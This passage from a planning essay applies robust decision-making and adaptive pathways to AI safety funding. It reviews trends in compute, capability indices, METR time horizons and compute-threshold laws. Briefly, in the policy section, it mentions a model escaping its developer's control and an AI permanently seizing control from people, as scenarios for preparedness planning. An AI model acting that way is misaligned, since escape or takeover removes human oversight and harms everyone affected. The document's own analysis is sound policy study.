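Here *N*ₛ and *N*ꜰ are the numbers of futures where Safety Valve succeeds and fails (2,227 and 51), and *E*ⱼ,ₛ and *E*ⱼ,ꜰ are policy *j*'s average regrets in each group. Safety Valve remained the better choice until φ reached nearly 10. Increasing φ from 1 to 10 raises the combined probability of the 51 bad futures from about 2% to about 19%. A planner therefore only needs to know whether that probability is above or below roughly 19%.

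In ordinary decision analysis, experts estimate many probabilities at the start. In Robust Decision Making, this step comes at the end, when only a few probabilities are left to judge and everyone can see which choice depends on them. The 19% is less reliable than it looks because it treats all the sampled futures within each group as equally likely, and because the analysts chose the ranges from which the computer drew them.

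Lempert and colleagues also asked a panel of RAND experts to invent surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. The panel suggested a technological leap, a global epidemic, and a future generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares nothing for what people value now. Adding the technological leap halved the critical odds to about five, or a combined probability of about 12%. Lempert and colleagues conceded that a better process would have found surprises that put the policy in real doubt. Danzig has a similar worry about planning with scenarios.

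### Adaptive pathways in the Dutch delta

Safety Valve did better than No Increase because it changed course when costs rose. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for planning such changes in advance. It illustrates the method with the IJsselmeer, a large lake, dammed off from the sea, that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry summers.

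The planners first define success, which in this case meant no floods for 100 years, water shortages no more than about once in ten years, and no damage to nature. They then test present policy against a range of scenarios. Here, the sea rose by 35 to 85 centimeters by 2100, and the Dutch population either fell from 16 million to 12 million or grew to 24 million. Every policy has a tipping point, where it stops meeting the objectives. The date it reaches that point, called its sell-by date, depends on the scenario.

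| Action | Estimated sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make lake levels more flexible | 2030–2040 | Minimal |
| Raise the lake 0.1 m with existing structures | 2050–2060 | Minimal |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Raise the lake 0.6 m and adapt the structures | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Medium |
| Raise the lake 1.1 m and adapt the structures | After 2100 | Medium |

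The planners join these actions into pathways on a diagram like a metro map, where each line ends at a tipping point and they must switch to another line. They start with small, cheap actions and keep the large ones possible, because the country may never need a large action and can still take one later. For instance, they might restrict building on land outside the dikes, or make sure that when a sluice is due for replacement, the new one can cope with a higher lake.

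Pathways also help people who disagree find a first step they can all accept. Haasnoot and colleagues drew preferred routes for someone who trusts government control, someone who puts the environment first and someone who trusts markets. The routes diverged later in the century, but all three could accept more efficient water use as a first step.

The planners give each signpost a trigger value to decide when to switch policies. The trigger has to come well before the current policy's sell-by date. If a policy will fail around 2055 and its replacement takes 15 years to plan and build, someone has to decide by 2040. The signal may not be clear by then. Sea level and land use change gradually and are fairly easy to follow, but river floods and droughts vary so much from year to year that a change in the climate can go undetected for a long time.

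The dates also depend on how the planners define success. Haasnoot and colleagues first used expert judgment and preliminary modeling to estimate that present policy would last about 30 years. Later model runs raised the estimate to about 50 years under the same once-in-ten-years standard.

The Dutch government now plans this way. The Delta Programme's *The approach* describes yearly progress reports, a full review every six years, and a Signal Group of scientific and government bodies that looks for new developments. The group's warning that sea level rise might be accelerating led to a national research program in 2019. The second six-yearly review, in September 2026, found that carrying on as before was not an option. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that the official in charge wants spending on water and climate adaptation to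 rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%. He also wants preparations to begin now for replacing the storm surge barrier near Rotterdam. The Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Deltaprogramma 2027* (2026) calls for reserving space along all the large waters for stronger dikes, which keeps that option open at a fairly low cost.

Carrying out the plans has gone less well. In the first phase of the freshwater program, from 2015 to 2021, nearly three quarters of the measures examined were late, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026). The program cost €513 million, 40% more than budgeted. A decree on the IJsselmeer's water level took effect five years late. A signpost was also delayed, since a project to measure the flow of one stretch of the Rhine continuously was four years late.

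The Dutch record is good evidence that regular reviews can change a government's assessment, and weaker evidence that the changes then happen on time. It can't show that adaptive planning beats the alternatives, because we can't observe how the Netherlands would have fared had it planned differently. AI planners would also have much less time. A review every six years is frequent enough for sea-level rise, but a foundation that expects a critical system in 2028 would have to review its plan every few months.

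### What waiting is worth

The Dutch can postpone their most expensive choices because they expect to know more later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of such postponement in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation. Their example was wild land that someone can develop now or later but cannot restore. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth in its natural state, developing it now has a hidden disadvantage, because they lose the chance to act on what they learn. This is true even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

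Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone an irreversible investment holds something like a stock option, and it uses up the option when it invests. The firm should therefore invest only if the project's expected benefit exceeds its cost by at least the value of keeping the choice open.

Suppose a safety program costs 10 and has a 0.5 chance of being needed, in which case it is worth 30. Buying it now has an expected value of 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5. Alternatively, the foundation can pay 1 to keep a small team together and monitor events, and buy the program only if it turns out to be needed. Starting late reduces the program's worth to 27. The expected value of waiting is

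0.5 × (27 − 10) − 1 = 7.5

Waiting is better by 2.5. Half the time the foundation avoids wasting 10, which is worth 5 on average. But it loses 1.5 on average by starting late and pays 1 for monitoring.

If delay reduces the program's worth to 22, the expected value of waiting is 0.5 × 12 − 1 = 5, the same as buying now. If its worth falls below 22, buying now is better. A training program that would be nearly as useful a year later is therefore a good candidate for postponement, unlike a defense that must be in place before an attack.

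The calculation needs only a rough probability. If the worth after delay is 27, waiting is better than both buying now and doing nothing for any chance of need between about 0.06 and 0.69. Two advisers who put that chance at 0.15 and 0.60 would both recommend waiting.

The quality of the warning matters more. The example assumes that the foundation always finds out in time when it needs the program. If it sometimes doesn't, waiting is worth less, and buying now is better once the foundation misses more than about 29% of the cases in which it needs the program. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* makes a related point about regulation. Lockdowns and border closures do the most good early in a pandemic, when officials know least, and by the time the evidence is complete the disease may have spread too far. AI systems that spread quickly through other systems could create the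 same problem for regulators.

Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice or leave it to someone else. A written trigger makes this harder because other people can see when the waiting should end.

### Robustness and resilience in AI policy

Some AI policy work already follows this approach. Xavier reports that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published scenarios for AI up to 2030 without probabilities. The scenarios ranged from a plateau to faster progress, and the OECD judged that the evidence ruled out none of them. Xavier proposes that public institutions adopt rules that remain usable whether progress slows, continues or speeds up.

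In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Isaak Mengesha (2026) applies Robust Decision Making to the safety policies of AI companies and describes a "robustness gap". The policies concentrate on preventing harm, through tests before release and limits on use, and give much less attention to how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. For example, they have no clear procedure for a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself, a situation that is neither safely contained nor an obvious catastrophe.

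Mengesha thinks the gap comes from incentives. Everyone benefits when society can absorb a shock, but a company that slows a release or pays for standby staff bears the cost alone. Companies also prefer vague plans, because vagueness helps them negotiate with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. In experiments modeled on climate change, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster, and cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know how much was enough.

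Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. A government body would publish scenarios, and AI labs, cloud companies and agencies would file what they would do in each one, when, and with what resources. The registry would be used to find gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The participants would not have to agree on how likely any scenario was, which makes the registry well suited to deep uncertainty. But it would only cover scenarios that someone had thought to publish, and a company could still file a plan it could not carry out.

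In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no comparable past cases to count, as insurers do with car crashes, and no accepted theory to calculate from, as astronomers do with asteroids, so they rely on judgment. A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of good judgment about very rare events, because nobody can check enough forecasts of such events. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

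*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) centers its approach on resilience. It favors measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and stronger defenses for likely targets of attack. It opposes policies that would keep powerful AI in a few hands, which it argues would concentrate power and create single points of failure. In terms of the regret table, those restrictions would, on its view, have high regret if AI turns out to be a technology that society can manage in familiar ways.

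Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against relying on the probabilities is strong, but it counts against confident low estimates as much as against high ones. A government that chooses resilience over prevention is betting that society will be able to recover from whatever happens. If an AI system permanently took control away from people, society could not recover, and the regret from having skipped prevention would be enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that stronger defenses also make such a disaster less likely, since an attacker or a runaway system has to get past them, but nobody can estimate that reduction well either.

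Mengesha takes a more moderate position, accepting that prevention still dominates the expected-value calculation for existential risks. But because so much effort already goes into prevention, Mengesha argues, some of the next dollars would do more good if spent on response. This argument holds even for someone who fears the worst outcomes, as long as smaller failures are also likely and response would stop some of them from growing.

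### Objections to robust plans

Critics can object that these methods still rely on probabilities, which are hidden in the choice of scenarios. The regret table is open to this objection. Suppose one board member adds a fourth future, a severe shock in which the all-trend plan scores 0, the mixed plan 35 and the all-event plan 90. The mixed plan's worst regret rises from 25 to 55 while the all-event plan's stays at 50, so the rule now recommends the all-event plan. The rule counts the new future in full even if its probability is one in a million.

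Adding a plan can have the same effect. Suppose someone adds to the original table a specialized emergency fund that would earn 10 if the trend holds, 20 if it runs fast and 110 in a shock. The board would never choose the fund, because its worst regret is 90. But the fund raises the best possible result in a shock from 70 to 110. This increases the mixed plan's worst regret to 65, so the board would again choose the all-event plan.

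Lempert and colleagues acknowledge several faults of this kind in Savage's rule, including that it is sensitive to unlikely disasters and easy for participants to manipulate. They use regret mainly to find a plan's weaknesses, and then ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify a different plan. The board can do the same with the severe shock. If the only other possibility is that the trend holds, the all-event plan is best only when the severe shock has a probability above about 0.36. A board member who thinks the shock is far less likely than that has no reason to change plans because of it. The choice of scenarios still matters, so people who disagree with the board should help write them.

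A second difficulty is that no plan is robust to everything. Safety Valve had a future in which even the best available policy did badly. In other futures, a good result may require expensive measures that would be wasted in almost any other case. Lempert and colleagues accept this, and want planners to finish with a clear list of the futures they have chosen to bet against. For the foundation, the list might include a theft that nobody detects, or a crisis in a country where its response team has no contacts. The board can then look for another funder to cover those cases, or openly accept the risk.

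People who are confident in the trend object instead that hedging takes effort away from the right plan. If the systems do arrive in 2028, the mixed plan earns 80 and the all-trend plan earns 100. In exchange for that loss of 20, the mixed plan earns 20 more than the all-trend plan if the trend runs fast and 35 more if a shock comes. Hedging is a mistake for someone who has good reason to trust the forecast. In the two-future version, the all-trend plan is the right choice for anyone who puts the probability of a shock below 0.36.

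Robustness can also be the wrong aim. Lempert and colleagues give the example of entrepreneurs who will risk a great deal for a chance at a fortune and would count an acceptable result in most futures as failure. A small research group with an unusual idea about AI safety may reasonably see its work the same way, especially if a larger funder supports many such groups.

The mixed plan's payoffs depend on half a budget buying more than half the benefit. If $5 million is too little for either a useful set of tests or a working response team, the mixed plan's payoffs might be only 45, 35 and 30. Its worst regret would then be 55, which is higher than the all-event plan's. The board should therefore find out how small a team could do each job before funding both.

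## How well AI trends have held

The board's all-trend plan earns its full 100 only if the six-month systems arrive in 2028. That date comes from extrapolating a few measured series. The main AI series are much shorter than the cost series that Farmer and Lafond studied, and several have changed slope since 2024.

### Training compute

The supply of computing power has grown fast and fairly steadily. Besides the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. It also reports that the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

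These rates can't all continue for long. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year from a 25% share while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it within about three years. If their use grew threefold a year instead, it would take nearly eight years. Planners can foresee this limit, which is rarely true of limits on test scores.

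Figures for individual models are less solid, because outsiders have to infer them. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan also credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a lab can match last year's model with about a sixth of the compute. If training compute grows fivefold and efficiency sixfold, the combined effect equals a 30-fold increase in compute. A planner who counts only training compute misses slightly more than half of that growth, measured in doublings.

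### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test makes a poor long-term series, since models soon get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 38 tests into one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They gave each model *m* a capability *C*ₘ, and each test *b* a difficulty *D*ᵦ and a slope αᵦ, and fitted the equation

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(αᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ))

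where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The models took overlapping sets of tests, so the fit can compare two models that never took the same one. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it can't. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a programming test and worse than it predicted on a test involving images. The single number still predicts time horizons well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in their logarithms.

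The best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended this trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is more than 11 times the bottom, even though the data fixed the slope to within about 20%. Time horizons grow exponentially with the index, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the time horizon after three years.

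AI progress may also not follow a single straight line. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both breaks roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Labs were also making more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. The finding uses data up to December 2025, some 20 months after the break in the index, and a planner could easily have kept using the old slope for much of that time.

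The speedup may not extend to every kind of work. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real change.

### Time horizons

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They noted that growth might have been faster in 2024. That August, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Early in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* calculated from METR's revised data that horizons were growing tenfold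 a year, or doubling about every three and a half months.

The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from 50 minutes in March 2025, the best model would have reached only about six hours by November 2026.

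That comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks. The early 2026 revision added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set. Part of the difference between six and 27 hours could therefore come from the tasks rather than the models.

METR's estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons is more robust than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. They also rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those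 tasks look shorter than they are. This could bias the doubling time, but it has not been tested.

Equal multiples of human time are also not equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The speed at which time horizons doubled within that range is a poor guide to how long later doublings will take.

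### What a wrong slope does to a plan

Suppose a planner wants to know when the best model's horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon is now 27 hours and doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6*d*

That is about 18 months at the old rate and 9.5 months at the new one. The foundation's six-month research project is about 1,000 hours of work, which is 5.2 doublings away.

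| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 18 months (about June 2028) | 9.5 months (September 2027) |
| Six-month project (1,000 hours) | 5.2 | 36 months (end of 2029) | 19 months (mid-2028) |

The evaluation team's forecast of 2028 therefore fits the new rate of progress. If progress slowed to the old rate, the team would finish about a year and a half before the systems it meant to test arrived. If the doubling time fell further, to 2.5 months, the systems would arrive around the end of 2027.

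The table's dates are rough because it combines a seven-month doubling time from the original tasks with a starting point from the newer ones. Errors in the starting point matter less than errors in the slope. If the true horizon differs from 27 hours by a factor of 2.3, the dates for both targets move by 1.2 doublings, which is about four months at the new rate and eight at the old. The slope error moves the date for the six-month project by 18 months, and it would move the date for a more distant target by more.

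These horizons also assume a success rate of only 50%. However, a 1,000-hour project might not require a 1,000-hour horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) points out that people can rarely split a one-hour task among several workers, but can almost always split a project that takes years. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them that kept good records might manage much longer projects. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might take two months. But it could work for a large class of software, and agents would then complete long projects sooner than the table implies.

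### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Until February 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

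OpenAI reported loss as the logarithm of perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses among at each step. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14% a year.

Researchers have long thought that a model's loss is easier to predict than its abilities, a view stated early on in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022). As labs increase compute, data and model size, loss falls smoothly, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got 8% of three-digit additions right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. The smooth trend relates loss to scale, not to time, so loss can follow it and still start falling faster if a lab scales up more quickly or finds better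 methods.

From 2023 to 2025, pretraining loss was a poor guide to what models could do. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from reasoning and post-training, neither of which affects pretraining loss, so a planner who tracked only loss would have seen almost no progress.

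In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, as loss broke its trend but the Epoch Capabilities Index and another index, MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a December 5 research note in which METR tries to explain the difference. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. It considers the note less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports.

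Nobody has settled why loss began to fall faster. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, the company fixed the problem around March 2026, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute all at once. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI had changed how its models divide text into units, which can affect the scores.

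For planning, the cause of the jump matters more than its size. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its models' loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. If AI systems are now speeding up the research themselves, the steep slope could last or get steeper. A few months of data from one company can't show which is happening, so extending the new slope through 2028 would be risky.

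### Forecasts by people

Forecasters can consider things that a trend line leaves out, such as a lab's plans or a coming chip shortage. In August 2021, the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on several AI tests. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). For MATH, a set of competition math problems, the median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best score was 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected a score that high until about 2025. They also underestimated progress on a broad knowledge test, but overestimated progress in making image classifiers resistant to deliberate tampering.

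Some later forecasts were too aggressive. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that horizons could reach eight hours by August 2025 if labs greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. The labs did scale it up, but progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November measurement of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but it used different tasks, so it doesn't settle whether that forecast was right.

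Forecasts of when AI will match people have moved much further. Sarma and colleagues compare two surveys of AI researchers conducted a year apart. In the later survey, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous one. The median for full automation of labor was 2116, 48 years earlier. Asking about the same milestone in a different way can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year change between surveys. Forecasts from prediction markets and compute-based models also moved earlier, so the direction of the change is better evidence than any of the dates.

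The *AI 2027* group has revised its dates in both directions. By August 2026, its most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that every forecaster in the group now expected it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

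The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI had caused most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone must be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

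A careful group can reasonably change its mind in response to such evidence, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also said it would not be surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times. A grant schedule tied to the group's central date would have needed rewriting within three months because of one estimate with a very wide range.

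### When confidence in a trend is misplaced

The record since 2024 broadly supports Sarma and colleagues' rating of compute as a robust signal and specific dates as a weak one. Compute follows the economics of hardware, and investment, which they also rate highly, reflects the bets of people who lose money if they are wrong. Both are easy to project, but they don't help much in predicting when an AI system could do six months of research. The evaluation team needs that date, and dates have been the least reliable forecasts. Test scores and time horizons lie in between, and a planner who uses them can look for several warning signs.

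One warning sign is a gap between AI's test results and its performance in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from the Epoch index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work lagged the tests by a constant factor of 33, AI would reach each milestone in real work about five doublings later than on the tests, or 18 months at the current rate. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

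These ratios are uncertain. Naam estimated the horizons from an index instead of using METR's measurements, and acknowledges objections that some tasks inside the companies may be impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both. But METR also finds that AI agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Research depends on such judgment, so the evaluation team has more reason to doubt its 2028 date.

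A trend is also less reliable when its causes have changed. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute and labs can no longer expand it so quickly. Automated research would tend to speed growth up. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's Anthropic study found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

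*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, offers a less dramatic explanation of the index's 2024 speedup, which came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but it did by a similar factor of about two in late 2025. Each company may therefore have had a single jump in pace when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. The combined trend hides this because it follows whichever company is ahead. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace rose once and will not keep rising. Planners can at least check each company's trend separately before extending the combined one.

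People can also change a trend by acting on it. Chipmakers used Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, to set their research schedules, which helped keep it true. A warning can have the opposite effect. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down, and if companies did so in response, the 2027 forecast would fail. That failure would not show that the danger had never been real.

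Measures change when people use them as targets. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that test questions leak into training data. If labs agreed to limits on pretraining loss, as OpenAI has proposed, they would have a reason to shift effort into reinforcement learning, which that loss does not measure. Planners can guard against this by also tracking tests with private questions and checking whether scores on them rise as fast as scores on public tests.

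The last warning sign is a test that has become too easy to tell the best models apart. METR's March 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. New tasks restored some of the range, but calibrating long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. For example, having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours.

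When a model scores near the top of a test's range, the result mainly gives a minimum for what the model can do. A result of "at least 16 hours" rules out some late arrival dates but no early ones. A planner who treats it as exactly 16 hours will tend to prepare too late.

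## Laws and limits tied to training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute has been one of the steadiest AI trends, and lawmakers based rules on it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers had to report current and planned training runs to the government, explain how they protected the finished models from theft, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. The first model known to have exceeded that threshold, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

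The European Union's AI Act set a lower threshold, classifying general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act returned to 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for safety duties, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

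### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the best available measure for choosing which models regulators should examine before anyone uses them. Developers can estimate it in advance, because they plan expensive training runs carefully. Cloud companies can verify it without seeing the model's design or data. With a given method, less compute generally means a weaker model. A compute threshold also spares small firms, since 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million at 2024 prices and 10²⁶ cost about $70 million.

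Training compute's connection with risk is looser. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. In the simplest linear case, the correlations along this chain multiply. If each of the three had a magnitude of 0.8, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk and conclude that it should serve only as a first filter. In their view, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should mostly determine which protective measures the law requires. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They also think most AI rules, such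 as those on copyright or discrimination in hiring, should not depend on compute.

This is a good answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, because their developers lose only the cost of the paperwork and tests. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is required to run the tests that would reveal the danger.

Part of the argument also depended on how labs trained models in 2024. Fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining, usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave it out when counting training compute, though a recital in the EU's AI Act includes it. Labs have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so counting only pretraining now leaves out more compute. Heim and Koessler foresaw that pretraining might come to matter less, but they expected any such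 change to be gradual.

### Too many models above the line

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a fixed threshold set at the compute of today's largest run will be only a tenth of the largest run's compute in about 17 months.

Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many models this would bring under the rules in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They divided that compute among large and small models in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals for 2028.

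| Year | Total above 10²⁵ by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a similar figure for the higher threshold. It projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. This agreement only modestly supports the forecasts, because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models.

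Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 through 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its 90% intervals. But this was an easy test, because they had also used those years to fit the model. Their totals also don't exactly match the number of models a regulator would oversee. The totals include old models that few people still use and models released only in China, which EU law would not cover, and they leave out modified versions that might count as new models.

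Even so, a European office staffed to oversee the 45 models of 2025 could face nearly four times as many by the end of 2028. Regulators can hire more people, lighten the duties for less risky models, or raise the compute threshold. The EU's AI Office has the authority to raise or lower it.

The last column of the table shows an alternative threshold that moves with the largest training run. The number of new models it covers stays at about 15 a year, because the simulation divides compute between the largest model and the rest in much the same way however large the total becomes. This would keep the workload steady, but a model could drop out of the rules just because a competitor had trained a larger one, without becoming any less dangerous.

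### Capable models below the line

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) warned that the compute needed for a given level of performance tends to drop significantly in a short time, as researchers improve hardware and software. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would need about 4 × 10²³ in December 2026, roughly 260 times less.

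A regulator who wanted the threshold to keep marking the capability that 10²⁶ operations produced in 2023 would now have to set it near 4 × 10²³. Epoch AI had counted at least 324 models above 10²³ by May 2025, so the lower threshold would probably cover hundreds of models, most of them far from the frontier. Raising the threshold reduces the number of models to supervise but exempts more capable ones. Heim and Koessler add that experience might show the capabilities of 2023 to be fairly harmless, which would be a reason to raise it.

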